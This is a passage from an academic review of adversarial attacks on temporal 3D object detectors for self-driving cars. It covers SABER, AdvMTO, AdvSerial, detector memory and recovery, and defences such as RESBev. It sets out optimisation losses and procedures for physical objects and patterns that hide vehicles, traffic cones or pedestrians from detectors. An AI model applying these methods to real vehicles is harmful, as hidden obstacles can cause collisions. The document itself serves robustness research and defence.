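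The direction of a change can matter more than its size. BEVFormer-Base kept 60% of its clean NDS on average across *RoboBEV*'s corruptions, many of which are easy to see. In the attack study it kept about 28%, although the pixel attacks changed no value by more than 5. Even among natural corruptions, visible change doesn't reliably predict harm. Motion blur shifts the overall distribution of pixel values least of the eight corruptions but lowers scores a lot, while bright light shifts it clearly and does little damage.

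*RoboBEV* therefore can't set an upper limit on how far adversarial error might accumulate. A closer control would shuffle the perturbations from a continuous attack among the frames. Each frame would then receive noise of the same strength and texture, but made for a different frame. Any extra accumulation in the original order would come from the attacker's choice of direction.

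## Adversarial objects that stay consistent across views and frames

The PGD attacks in the earlier experiments compute a new perturbation for every frame. To do this to a car on the road, an attacker would have to intercept the images from all six cameras several times a second, run dozens of gradient steps through the detector each time, and change the pixels before the car used them. Anyone with that much control over the camera feed could replace the images outright. An attacker could use a roadside screen without breaking into the car, but would have to update the picture in real time as the car moved.

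An adversarial object placed in the scene enters the detector's history without further action by the attacker, because the cameras record it for as long as it is in view. If the object is stationary, the alignment step helps the attack by moving the object's old features into the same grid cells as its current ones. *AdvMTO*, for example, keeps one object at a fixed position in the world and renders it into both the history frames and the current frame.

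A real object automatically has a consistent position and appearance across cameras and frames, but its effect on the detector may still appear and disappear as distance and angle change. An attacker therefore has to optimise for a lasting effect, and researchers have to measure how long it lasts separately from the object's consistency.

### An object beside the target

*SABER* (CVPR 2026) is the final version of *The Meeseeks Mesh*, which Li, Xiang and colleagues first posted in 2025. They place an object next to the target vehicle, without touching it, to try to make the detector miss or misplace the vehicle. Zhu and colleagues had attached their 3D consistent patch to the target itself.

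The object starts as a plain cylinder, two metres high and 0.6 metres wide, standing 10 centimetres from the vehicle's rear right corner. The attack is universal, meaning that the same object has to work next to any vehicle. Li, Xiang and colleagues optimised the object on the 28,130 training keyframes of nuScenes and tested it on the 6,019 validation keyframes. Like the patch of Zhu and colleagues, the object has a single 3D position, and a differentiable renderer draws it into each camera's image from there.

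The renderer also has to hide the parts of the object that are behind something else. When the object overlaps an annotated vehicle or pedestrian in the image, the 2025 version compares their distances from the camera. If the object is farther away, a segmentation model outlines whatever is in front, and the procedure removes the hidden part. Distance alone can give the wrong answer, because a vehicle's nearest corner may be closer to the camera than the object even when the vehicle doesn't block it. *SABER* therefore adds a second check on the ground plane.

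The optimisation changes the object's vertices *V* and colours *C* to minimise

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha L_{\text{loc}} + \beta L_{\text{sim}}.$$

*L*<sub>cls</sub> is the sum of the detector's scores in the area of the target vehicle. *L*<sub>loc</sub> is the negative of the distance between the predicted box and the true one, so minimising it moves the predicted box away from the true one. *L*<sub>sim</sub> is the cosine similarity between the BEV features of the images with the object and those of the original images. Lowering it disturbs the whole BEV grid and should cause false detections away from the target.

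The test by Li, Xiang and colleagues does not support their claim that this use of BEV features keeps the attack effective over several frames. On BEVDet, the object lowered mAP to 0.1506 with *L*<sub>cls</sub> alone, to 0.1311 with *L*<sub>loc</sub> added, and to 0.1298 with all three terms, so the feature term lowered mAP by a further 0.0013. BEVDet also uses no past frames, so the test could not have shown a benefit over time.

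### Colour does most of the damage

*SABER* also separates the effect of the object's shape from that of its colours, again on BEVDet.

| Object in the scene | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3942 | 0.3086 |
| Plain cylinder | 0.3579 | 0.2625 |
| Shape optimised | 0.3505 | 0.2519 |
| Colours optimised | 0.2136 | 0.1357 |
| Shape and colours optimised | 0.2097 | 0.1298 |

The plain cylinder lowers NDS by 0.036, presumably mostly by hiding part of the scene. Optimising both shape and colours lowers it by another 0.148, and optimising colours alone achieves 97% of that further drop. The comparison with an unoptimised object, which the patch study by Zhu and colleagues lacked, is a strength.

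Two details of the set-up make the drop to 0.2097 look larger than a single roadside object could cause. First, the test scenes contained 15 objects. In a separate test with one object at a random position, BEVDet's NDS fell from 0.387 with the plain cylinder to 0.343 with the optimised one. Second, the ablation scores match those that Li, Xiang and colleagues report without occlusion handling, when the renderer draws the object in front of everything. With occlusion handling, BEVDet's NDS under attack is 0.268.

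Adversarial training reduced the damage somewhat. *SABER* replaced a tenth of BEVDet's training data with PGD examples and fine-tuned the model for two epochs. NDS with the optimised object in the scene rose from 0.210 to 0.234, while NDS on clean images fell from 0.394 to 0.378. The object was optimised against the original BEVDet, so an attacker who targeted the fine-tuned model would probably do more damage.

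### Did past frames protect BEVDet4D?

Li, Xiang and colleagues optimised a separate object against each of BEVDet, BEVDet4D and the small version of BEVFormer. They measured success by how far the number of detected vehicles fell when the optimised object replaced the plain one. A vehicle counted as detected if a predicted box of any class overlapped it enough, which for the success rates below means an intersection over union of at least 0.3.

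| Detector | Occlusion handling | NDS, plain object | NDS, optimised object | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | No | 0.358 | 0.210 | 61.3% |
| BEVDet4D | No | 0.416 | 0.276 | 32.1% |
| BEVFormer | No | 0.459 | 0.288 | 46.3% |
| BEVDet | Yes | 0.373 | 0.268 | 44.7% |
| BEVDet4D | Yes | 0.430 | 0.339 | 44.1% |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 0.468 | 0.338 | 32.5% |

Li, Xiang and colleagues attribute the attack's low success rate against BEVDet4D (32.1%) to the detector's use of several frames, citing the 2023 study by Xie and colleagues. But the rate is low only without occlusion handling. With occlusion handling, the attack succeeds at almost the same rate against BEVDet4D and BEVDet, and at a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7 it does slightly better against BEVDet4D (59% compared with 55%). Occlusion handling also raised the success rate against BEVDet4D, although hiding part of the object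 should weaken the attack, as it did for the other two detectors. Li, Xiang and colleagues do not explain this reversal, so the 32.1% rate is poor evidence about the effect of using several frames.

The 2023 study also gives little support to their explanation, because it left BEVDet4D's older frame clean, whereas here the object should be in both frames.

BEVDet4D loses slightly less NDS than BEVDet: 0.140 compared with 0.148 without occlusion handling, and 0.092 compared with 0.105 with it. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that history helps a little against a fixed pattern, but two separately trained networks could easily differ by this much for other reasons.

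BEVFormer is harder to compare with BEVDet and BEVDet4D because its larger images left room in memory for only two objects per image during optimisation, half as many as for the other two. The search for an effective attack on it may therefore have been weaker. BEVFormer lost the most NDS of the three, but for vehicles alone, with occlusion handling, it kept 52% of its mAP, while BEVDet kept 36% and BEVDet4D 39%.

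### Transfer between detectors

Because an attacker may not know which detector a car uses, *SABER* also tests each object on the other two detectors. The NDS scores from these tests are without occlusion handling.

| Detector under attack | Plain object | Object made for BEVDet | Object made for BEVDet4D | Object made for BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.231 | 0.287 |
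| BEVDet4D | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.276 | 0.331 |
| BEVFormer | 0.459 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.288 |

The object optimised against BEVDet does two thirds as much damage to BEVDet4D as the one optimised against BEVDet4D itself. BEVDet uses no past frames, so an attacker can do most of this damage without optimising against them. The remaining third may come from optimising against BEVDet4D's fusion of two frames, or just from using BEVDet4D's own weights.

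Against BEVFormer, the object optimised for BEVDet4D does about as much damage as the one optimised for BEVDet, with scores of 0.404 and 0.405 respectively. Both do about a third of the damage of the object optimised for BEVFormer itself. Optimising against one temporal detector therefore does not appear to make an object more effective against temporal detectors in general. The pattern in the table follows the detectors' architecture more closely than their use of history, since BEVDet and BEVDet4D share most of their design.

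Adversarial objects also seem to transfer less well when they stand beside the target than when they are attached to it. With the BEVDet4D object, BEVFormer kept 73% of the vehicle mAP it had with the plain object. When Yang and colleagues attached perturbations to the targets, BEVFormer kept 29% of its clean mAP for cars. Their data came from a simulator, so the difference is only suggestive.

### No test isolates the history

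None of these results separates the effect of past frames from that of the current images, because no test removes the object from the past frames alone. *SABER* compares different objects or different detectors. These comparisons show that an object can harm detectors that use past frames, but they do not measure how much of the harm came through those frames.

The contents of the history are also uncertain. Li, Xiang and colleagues choose the object's position from the current frame, in the car's own coordinates, and keep it fixed across the temporal inputs. The 2025 version does not specify whether they correct this position for the car's movement when they draw the earlier frames. If they do not, the object would travel with the car. At 50 km/h and half a second between frames, alignment would then place its old features about seven metres from its current ones, or almost nine BEVDet4D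 cells away. If they do correct it, the object would stay in place on the road, but a moving target would have been next to it only in the current frame. In either case, the history may contain a weaker attack on the target than the current images do.

The physical test leaves the same question open. The researchers printed the object's pattern, photographed it with one camera placed at six positions in turn, and ran BEVDet on the images. The attack made the detector misplace some vehicles and miss others, and it disturbed predictions in views that did not contain the object. However, BEVDet does not use earlier frames, and the photographs were not taken during a drive past the object.

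### How long the effect has to last

A driving simulation by Yang and colleagues gives a sense of how long an attack must hide a vehicle to cause a collision. Their simple planner accelerates to 16 metres per second if the detector finds nothing within 20 metres ahead. Otherwise it slows to match the vehicle in front, which was travelling at 8 metres per second. When that vehicle carried a perturbed patch and object, the car behind accelerated and hit it. At the full speed difference of 8 metres per second, a 20-metre gap closes in 2.5 seconds. That is five keyframes at the nuScenes rate, and detecting the vehicle in any of them would make the car slow down at least briefly.

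In *SABER*, the success rate against BEVDet was 93% for vehicles 40 to 60 metres away, 78% at 20 to 40 metres, and 37% within 20 metres. These are averages over different vehicles, not measurements from one car's approach, but they suggest that the object loses much of its effect as the car gets close. A recurrent detector would then reach close range with badly corrupted features in memory, but with more reliable new images. Whether it recovered in time would depend on how quickly the new images replaced the old features.

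For a detector with memory, the order of failures can matter as much as their number. Suppose an object hides a car from the current images in 20 of 40 keyframes, and a detector that also uses the previous keyframe finds the car if it is visible in either one. The detector never misses the car if the object hides it in every other keyframe, but misses it 19 times if the 20 keyframes are consecutive. Real detectors do not follow this rule exactly, but it explains why an attacker might optimise for hiding the car in consecutive frames.

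Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, do this for a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras. Their loss gives each frame *t* a score *S*<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 when the detector's confidence falls below its threshold. Over *T* frames, the loss is

$$L_{\text{serial}} = 1-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t S_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t},\qquad w_t=\alpha^{T-t}\Big(1+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\prod_{j=i}^{t-1}S_j\Big).$$

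The sum of products in *w*<sub>t</sub> counts how many frames in a row the pattern has just succeeded in, so a detection that breaks a long run adds more to the loss. For illustration, with eight frames and both α and λ set to 1, a single detection gives a loss of 0.03 in frame 1 and 0.22 in frame 8.

### Does temporal fusion filter out inconsistent patterns?

Huang, Ren and colleagues optimised their pattern against detectors that process each image separately. They then tested it on Sparse4D-v3, a temporal 3D detector that carries object candidates, rather than a BEV grid, from frame to frame. They compared it with seven earlier patterns on nuScenes-mini. The success rate is the share of pedestrians the detector missed, and AP is average precision.

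| Pattern | Success rate | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.01% | 59.97% |
| T-SEA | 36.21% | 57.64% |
| AdvReal | 36.21% | 57.60% |
| AdvPatch | 40.53% | 60.73% |
| TRD-Patch | 41.36% | 61.01% |
| AdvTexture | 42.59% | 56.82% |
| NatPatch | 57.82% | 53.34% |
| AdvTshirt | 64.61% | 54.51% |
| AdvSerial | 65.84% | 51.91% |

T-SEA and AdvReal have almost no effect. Huang, Ren and colleagues write that the two methods' inconsistent perturbations are "effectively filtered out by the detector's temporal aggregation module", and that AdvSerial overcomes this by being consistent. The mechanism is plausible, and the example with alternating failures shows how it could work, but the table is poor evidence for it.

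AdvTshirt is the main evidence against the idea that temporal fusion filters out patterns that were not optimised for consistency. It was trained without the serial loss, yet its success rate is within 1.3 percentage points of AdvSerial's. NatPatch also does well without that training. All the success rates in the table match whole-number counts out of 486, so AdvSerial probably succeeded on only six more pedestrians than AdvTshirt.

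Poor transfer is a simpler explanation for the patterns that failed. The earlier patterns were official releases made for YOLO-v2, a much older single-image detector, and patterns often lose their effect on a different network even when it has no memory. YOLO-v12n also processes each image separately, so it has no temporal module to filter out the patterns, yet it still found 95% of pedestrians with T-SEA, 93% with AdvReal and 92% with AdvSerial.

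Huang, Ren and colleagues also did not run Sparse4D-v3 without its temporal fusion. If T-SEA and AdvReal still failed without it, the memory could not be the reason. A second useful test would compare AdvSerial's pattern with a version optimised without the serial loss. They did not run this test on Sparse4D-v3, but on YOLO-v5n, adding the loss to their other two components raised the success rate from 86.4% to 89.9%. They also do not describe how they drew the patterns onto the nuScenes pedestrians, so it is unclear whether every pattern followed the person correctly between cameras and frames.

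The two measures in the table are also inconsistent. AdvSerial nearly doubles the share of missed pedestrians but lowers AP by only eight points, and AP is higher with either AdvPatch or TRD-Patch than with no pattern. This may be because many boxes remained but with lower confidence, so they would fall below the detection threshold but still count towards AP.

The tracking results give better evidence that unbroken runs matter, but they concern the tracker, which links detections from successive frames into paths. With DeepSORT, a tracker that depends on a separate detector, the longest run of missed frames was 74 with AdvSerial, 39 with AdvReal and 10 with no pattern. With ByteTrack, the longest runs were 47, 17 and 8 frames, respectively. But against QDTrack, which Huang, Ren and colleagues describe as using temporal fusion, AdvReal had a higher success rate than AdvSerial (37% compared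 with 29%). This conflicts with their explanation of the Sparse4D-v3 results, which implies that temporal fusion should have filtered out AdvReal.

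## Same current image, different history: the 2026 AdvMTO experiment

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues gave BEVFormer the same attacked image twice, once after clean frames and once after attacked ones, to measure how much of the attack works through the detector's memory. The network, the current image and the attacker's pattern were identical in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the history. Earlier tests on camera-based BEV detectors changed the perturbation, the detector or the baseline along with the history.

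### A traffic cone in the car's path

The adversarial object is a traffic cone, and the attack aims to make the detector miss the cone itself, whereas the object in *SABER* hides a vehicle next to it. Cui and colleagues used 2D Gaussian splatting to model the cone as 15,819 small coloured discs, then drew it into the front-camera images of nuScenes. Against BEVFormer, the attacker could change only the discs' colours, each channel by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 20 of 255 brightness levels). Random colour changes that distorted the image about as much did not weaken detection, so any weakening comes from the particular pattern of changes.

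The test used one moment near the middle of each of the 150 official validation scenes. Cui and colleagues placed the cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car, at three positions 25 centimetres apart. They kept only the placements where BEVFormer and two camera-LiDAR detectors all recognised the unaltered cone, so the results apply to cones that are easy to detect. This left 181 of the 450 placements, in 86 scenes.

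For each placement, the AdvMTO experiment emptied BEVFormer's memory and rebuilt it from the preceding frames of the scene. These histories spanned 17 to 22 frames, or roughly 8 to 11 seconds at two keyframes per second. The cone stayed at one spot in the world and appeared in an earlier image only if the front camera had that spot in view.

The car's speed determines how often the cone could affect the memory. At 50 km/h, the car covers about seven metres between keyframes, and BEVFormer's grid reaches about 51 metres ahead, so the cone would have been on the grid in only the six most recent past frames. If the car was standing still, the cone was on the grid in every past frame, seen from the same angle each time. The published scores average over both kinds of scene.

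The renderer also draws the cone in front of everything in the camera image, even a vehicle that should hide it. This matters more for the history than for the current frame, because the cone is farther away in the earlier frames and so more likely to have traffic in front of it.

### The target score

The main measure is the target score, the highest confidence that the detector gives to any traffic-cone box centred within one metre of the inserted cone:

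$$\mathrm{TS}=\max\big\{\,s_i:\ \text{box } i \text{ is a traffic cone},\ \lVert\mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{c}_{\text{cone}}\rVert\le 1\text{ m}\,\big\}.$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the confidence of box *i* and **c**<sub>i</sub> is its centre on the ground plane. If there is no such box, the score is zero. Cui and colleagues averaged the score within each scene and then across scenes. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered a placement's score from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

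Unlike mAP and NDS, the target score tracks a single object and can show a drop in confidence before the detection disappears. But it ignores other classes, so if BEVFormer confidently detected a barrier where the cone stands, the target score would be zero even though a car would still have a reason to stop.

### Passing gradients back through the memory

Let *p* be the cone's colours, *X*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) the images at past frame *j*, and *h*<sub>j</sub> the memory after that frame. Leaving out the car's recorded positions and the timestamps, BEVFormer computes

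$$h_j=\Phi_{\text{hist}}\big(h_{j-1},X_j(p)\big)\quad (j=1,\dots,m),\qquad y_t=\Phi_{\text{cur}}\big(h_m,X_t(p)\big).$$

The attacker's loss *L* depends only on the current output *y*<sub>t</sub>. Written out over all past frames, its gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_t}\frac{dX_t}{dp}}_{\text{current image}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}\,\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial h_{m-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{j+1}}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial X_j}\frac{dX_j}{dp}}_{\text{history}}.$$

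Full-prefix optimisation keeps the whole expression. Stop-gradient optimisation treats *h*<sub>m</sub> as a constant, which removes the sum and leaves only the first term. Both methods keep the adversarial cone in the history during optimisation, so the stop-gradient attacker still works against a contaminated memory. Its gradient, however, does not include how a colour change would alter that memory.

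The factors ∂*h*<sub>k</sub>/∂*h*<sub>k−1</sub> describe how much of a change in the memory survives an update, and correspond to the fraction *r* in the crude model of a recurrent memory. If *r* were 0.36, a change made four updates before the latest memory would have less than 2% of the effect of an equal change in the latest one. Full-prefix optimisation would then mostly shape the last few past frames, even though it computes gradients for every past frame.

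Stop-gradient takes less memory and compute, and Li and colleagues used it to train BEVFormer. *Fast-BEV* (2023), a paper on another multi-frame detector, attributes that choice to memory limits and calls it "not optimal". In *Temporal Enhanced Training of Multi-view 3D Object Detector via Historical Object Prediction* (2023), keeping the history's gradients in just the last two encoder layers increased BEVFormer's training time by 30%. A full-prefix attack has to keep gradients through every memory update.

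### What the current frame and the history each contribute

Cui and colleagues optimised one cone with each method, using the same colour limit and number of updates. They tested each cone with two histories. The clean history contained the unaltered cone, and the adversarial history contained the same altered cone as the current image.

| Cone in the current image | Cone in the history | Target score | Successes out of 181 |
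|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.7933 | Does not apply |
| Full-prefix | Unaltered | 0.2390 | 129 |
| Full-prefix | Full-prefix | 0.1029 | 155 |
| Stop-gradient | Unaltered | 0.2291 | 132 |
| Stop-gradient | Stop-gradient | 0.1253 | 152 |

For the full-prefix cone, the score falls by 0.6904. Altering the cone in the current image alone accounts for 0.5543 (80%) of the drop, and altering the history accounts for the remaining 0.1361 (20%). For the stop-gradient cone, the shares are 84% and 16%.

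The history can seem more important when the same scores are compared with the current image already under attack. An adversarial history then removed 57% of the confidence that the full-prefix cone still had and raised the number of successes by 26. Clean history therefore protected BEVFormer in some cases, but the attack still succeeded in 71% of placements with a clean history.

The difference of 0.1361 directly measures error accumulation. It is better evidence than the feature errors Xie and colleagues measured in 2023, which levelled off after the third frame, because it was measured on a detection, with the current image held fixed. Cui and colleagues did not vary the number of attacked frames, so the result does not show whether the damage grows with that number.

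Most of the history effect occurs even without gradients through the memory. The stop-gradient cone also gains 0.1038 from an adversarial history, about three quarters of the full-prefix cone's gain. Colours that hide the cone in the current image evidently have some of the same effect in the earlier images. Experiments that ignore the memory's gradients may therefore understate the damage from a persistent object, though only moderately in this case.

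An adversarial history could lower the score by filling the memory with misleading features, or simply by failing to supply the evidence that an ordinary cone would have left there. A third history with no cone would help separate these explanations. If its score were also close to 0.10, the adversarial frames would have done no more harm than frames without a cone. Cui and colleagues made a related comparison, but only with LiDAR.

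### Why the two methods change places

The full-prefix cone scores lower than the stop-gradient cone with adversarial history, but higher with clean history. We should expect this when a single pattern has to serve two purposes.

For small colour changes, let **a** be the direction that lowers the score fastest through the current image and **b** the corresponding direction through the history. A colour change **p** of length one then lowers the score by **a** · **p** with clean history and by (**a** + **b**) · **p** with adversarial history. The stop-gradient method chooses **p** along **a**, and the full-prefix method chooses it along **a** + **b**. If θ is the angle between these directions, the drops are:

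| Method | Clean history | Adversarial history |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | \|**a**\| | \|**a** + **b**\| cos θ |
| Full-prefix | \|**a**\| cos θ | \|**a** + **b**\| |

The full-prefix attacker accepts slightly less damage through the current image in order to do more through the memory. This brings no benefit if the history is clean.

The model also predicts that the weaker method's drop is the same fraction, cos θ, of the stronger method's drop in both columns. The measured fractions are 0.98 with clean history (0.5543 / 0.5642) and 0.97 with adversarial history (0.6680 / 0.6904). They may match partly by luck, because the drops are large and the real limit applies to each colour value rather than to the length of **p**. Still, fractions so close to 1 suggest that the best pattern for the current image is nearly the best pattern overall, which would explain why the extra gradients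 help so little.

### How certain the difference is

Three placements in the same scene share almost the same images, so they are not independent tests. Cui and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes 10,000 times to compute 95% confidence intervals.

| Full-prefix minus stop-gradient | Target score | Success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial history | −0.0224 (−0.0402 to −0.0056) | +1.66 (−1.68 to +5.46) |
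| Clean history | +0.0099 (+0.0028 to +0.0195) | −1.66 (−3.72 to 0.00) |

Both score intervals exclude zero, but both success-rate intervals include it. The difference in success rate is only three placements in each case. Full-prefix optimisation reliably lowered the detector's confidence in this cone in these scenes, but it is unclear whether it hid the cone more often.

The intervals cover variation between scenes and treat the two optimised cones as fixed. A second run of either method could produce a somewhat different cone, and two runs might differ by as much as 0.02. The main full-prefix run also reached its best validation score at the last of its 20 updates, so the attack may still have been improving when it stopped.

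Cui and colleagues give no interval for the effect of the history. But chance is unlikely to explain that effect, because it is about five to six times as large as the difference between the methods and appears with both cones.

### Past LiDAR sweeps in BEVFusion

One of the camera-LiDAR detectors, BEVFusion, combines the current camera images with the current LiDAR sweep and nine past ones. A sweep is one full rotation of the sensor, and nuScenes records 20 per second, so this history goes back less than half a second. Cui and colleagues changed the cone's shape as well as its colours for this test. They then compared three ways of building the history:

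| Cone in the past sweeps | Unaltered cone's score | Adversarial cone's score | Drop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.3267 | 0.1912 | 0.1355 | 77.90% |
| Copied from the current sweep | 0.3949 | 0.2459 | 0.1490 | 58.56% |
| Measured anew in each sweep | 0.4434 | 0.1802 | 0.2632 | 82.32% |

The third row is the realistic case, because a moving sensor hits slightly different parts of the cone on each rotation. Compared with a cone that appears only in the current sweep, a realistic adversarial history lowers the final score by 0.0108, with an interval from a decrease of 0.0320 to an increase of 0.0112, so perturbing the past sweeps as well gave no clear gain. The 4.4-point difference in success rate is also compatible with zero.

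The drop nevertheless almost doubles, from 0.1355 to 0.2632. Almost all of the increase comes from the unaltered cone, which is easier to detect when it appears in every sweep. The detector ends up at about the same score either way, so the larger drop does not show that an adversarial history makes the attack much stronger.

This fits the idea of missing evidence better than that of accumulating error. Past returns from an ordinary cone help BEVFusion detect it, while those from the adversarial cone neither help nor clearly harm detection. The same may not be true of BEVFormer, which stores learned features rather than raw points and keeps them for much longer.

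The success rate for the cone that is absent from past sweeps probably overstates the attack. Cui and colleagues used the same 181 placements for all three rows, and the unaltered cone averages only 0.3267 in the first row, so some placements were probably below the threshold of 0.3 before any attack. The copied history would instead have put the success rate 24 points too low, and the interval for that difference, from 15 to 33 points, excludes zero.

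### One object at one distance

The experiment tested one cone design, digitally inserted into recorded images, and assumed a white-box attacker. Printing the design would change its colours, and filming it with a real camera would add exposure effects, blur and shadows. Cui and colleagues leave tests with a manufactured object to future work.

The effect also depends on distance. In a separate test with a cone optimised for several headings, the average scores were 0.07 at 6.5 metres, 0.28 at 8 metres and 0.60 at 10 metres. A car moving at 50 km/h goes from 10 metres away to 6.5 in a quarter of a second, so it would probably have detected the cone just before losing it.

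This weakness may have made past frames contribute less to the damage. When the car is moving, most past frames show the cone from farther away, where its colours hide it less well, so the detector's memory may still contain usable evidence of the cone. An attacker who optimised the colours to prevent detection along the whole approach, instead of at one moment near its end, might corrupt the memory more.

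### Adversarial history with a clean current image

Cui and colleagues tested three of the four possible combinations of clean and adversarial inputs. The fourth, an adversarial history followed by an unaltered cone in the current image, would show how much the memory alone can impair detection.

The fourth score cannot be calculated from the other three. If the two effects add up, the history would lower the score by 0.1361 again, from 0.79 to 0.66. If the history instead removes the same proportion of the confidence each time, it would lower the score to 0.34. An unaltered cone would still score above the threshold on average in both cases, but only slightly in the second.

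Cui and colleagues tested all four combinations of attacked and unattacked sensors on DeepInteraction, the other camera-LiDAR detector, and the results show that testing only three can be misleading. Attacking the LiDAR alone lowered the target score by 0.177, but adding a LiDAR attack to a camera attack lowered it by only a further 0.033. Without the LiDAR-only test, the LiDAR would seem to account for 6% of the total damage, although attacking it alone does a third as much damage as attacking both sensors. The 20% share for BEVFormer's history could be too low for the same reason.

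In the LiDAR results from *ATLAS*, by contrast, attacked past frames did far more harm when the current frame was also attacked. If BEVFormer behaved this way, its score in the fourth combination would stay above 0.66. The *ATLAS* success rate of about 15% when only the past frames were attacked may be slightly too low, because the simulated laser sometimes failed to fire and left some of those frames clean.

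The closest test for cameras is still the 2022 study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, whose detector had neither a BEV grid nor a recurrent memory.

### How quickly a detector recovers

The fourth combination also occurs when an attack has just stopped, because the history still contains attacked frames. *ATLAS* tested how four LiDAR detectors recover by alternating 32 attacked frames with 32 clean ones, at ten frames per second. The largest improvement came with the first clean frame. For PTT, which uses object proposals from 32 frames, that frame cut the success rate of the removal attack from about 85% to about 10%, although the proposals from the other 31 frames were still from the attack. The rate then declined steadily as clean frames replaced the attacked ones.

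The design of these detectors determines when they fully recover. CenterPoint-4f, which combines four LiDAR frames, has an entirely clean window at the fourth clean frame, after 0.4 seconds. PTT takes longer because each of its stored proposals is based on four frames, so the last trace of the attack disappears at the 35th clean frame. Most of the practical recovery happens much sooner, as the steep first drop shows.

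Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque make a similar argument about video trackers in *See No Evil* (2025). They attack trackers that follow whatever object a user describes in words, including one with a memory of *T* frames. They argue that one successful attack affects the next *T* − 1 frames, until the corrupted entry leaves the memory. This doesn't measure how strong the effect is, and it holds only if the error stays in its own entry. With recurrent fusion, the error could pass into newer entries and last longer.

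A recurrent BEV detector has no fixed number of frames after which it is certain to recover from an adversarial error. *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception* (2023) reports that, on clean data, information from frames more than 16 steps back still improved the detector's current predictions. A memory that keeps useful information for that long might also keep errors, unless new images correct errors more readily than they overwrite correct features.

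The closest measurements on recurrent models come from simulated robots. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that control a robot from camera images and keep a learned internal state from frame to frame. They varied which frames they perturbed and scored performance over several attack strengths, where 1 means no loss. The table gives the scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, averaged over the five kinds of attack.

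| Frames perturbed | Score under attack | Score with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Zhang and colleagues infer from the damage caused by attacking every second frame that the internal state does not fully recover during one clean frame. But attacking half the frames reduces performance about half as much as attacking all of them (0.26 compared with 0.48), which could happen even if nothing carried over. The result for every fourth frame is more informative because the drop is 0.07, less than the 0.12 expected if it were proportional to the number of frames attacked. Three clean frames in a row therefore seem to do more than dilute the attack.

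They also found that attacks in the first half of an episode do more harm than attacks in the second half, and they attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's internal state. However, a robot that has lost its balance is still off balance after its memory has recovered, so the comparison doesn't separate errors in the agent's memory from errors in its physical state. This problem doesn't arise for a detector running on recorded nuScenes images, because its mistakes can't change the next image.

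A recovery test on BEVFormer would need only a small change to the *AdvMTO* procedure. The experimenter would switch to the unaltered cone after an adversarial history and record the target score at each clean frame, alongside the score from an entirely clean history. Both the number of clean frames and the time between them would matter. Four clean frames take 0.4 seconds at the rate used in *ATLAS*, but two seconds at the keyframe rate of nuScenes, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

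## Using memory as a defence: RESBev and latent occupancy tracking

A detector under attack may still have a good record of the scene from a moment ago. Two methods from 2026, RESBev for cameras and latent occupancy tracking for LiDAR, adjust that record for the car's own motion and use it to estimate what the current BEV grid should contain. They depend on the history being more reliable than the current input, whereas adversarial training and training on corrupted images try to make a network process bad input better. Clean history softened an attack in the study by Xie and colleagues, but adversarial history strengthened one in *AdvMTO*. A defence that relies on memory therefore also has to work when the history is perturbed.

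### RESBev: predicting the current grid

In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues first tested where and how to repair corrupted features. They used Lift, Splat, Shoot on a segmentation task, in which the network marks the grid cells that vehicles occupy. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the area where predicted and real vehicles overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

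With noisy images, repairing the BEV grid gave an IoU of 31.6%, while repairing the image features gave 16.4% and repairing the final output 18.7%. Fusing past and current grids recurrently gave 22.3%. Predicting the current grid from the past alone, without using the current images at all, gave 30.1%. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that a detector should use its history to make a prediction before it looks at the corrupted images. RESBev does this at each frame:

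1. The detector's usual encoder converts the current images into a BEV grid, which may be corrupted.
2. A predictor takes the repaired grid from the previous frame and a description of how the car has moved. It compresses the grid from 200 by 200 cells to 25 by 25, estimates how the scene has changed, and expands the result into a predicted grid.
3. A second module, the reconstructor, uses attention to search the current grid for features that fit the prediction.
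4. It adds these features to the prediction, scaled by a learned gate α between 0 and 1.
5. The detection or segmentation head uses the repaired grid, which also becomes the history for the next frame.

With *f* for the grids, the fourth step is

$$f_t^{\text{rec}} = f_t^{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(f_t^{\text{pred}},\,f_t^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

The gate can block the current images but not the prediction, so the attention term has to cancel any false object in the prediction.

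Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on pairs of nuScenes frames. They corrupted the current frame in every pair and the earlier frame in a random subset of pairs. The clean current grid was the target for both the prediction and the repair. The training corruptions were fog, bright light, lost frames, PGD and FGSM (a one-step gradient attack). The tests added five others, including C&W, which balances the damage to the output against the size of the change to the input.

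They attached RESBev to four segmentation networks and two 3D detectors. For the larger BEVFormer, they compared it with BEVDiffuser, which removes noise from BEV features with a diffusion model. These are the NDS scores, averaged over three levels of severity:

| Images | BEVFormer | With BEVDiffuser | With RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.518 | 0.537 | 0.533 |
| FGSM | 0.301 | 0.443 | 0.502 |
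| PGD | 0.282 | 0.409 | 0.502 |
| C&W (not in training) | 0.228 | 0.382 | 0.499 |
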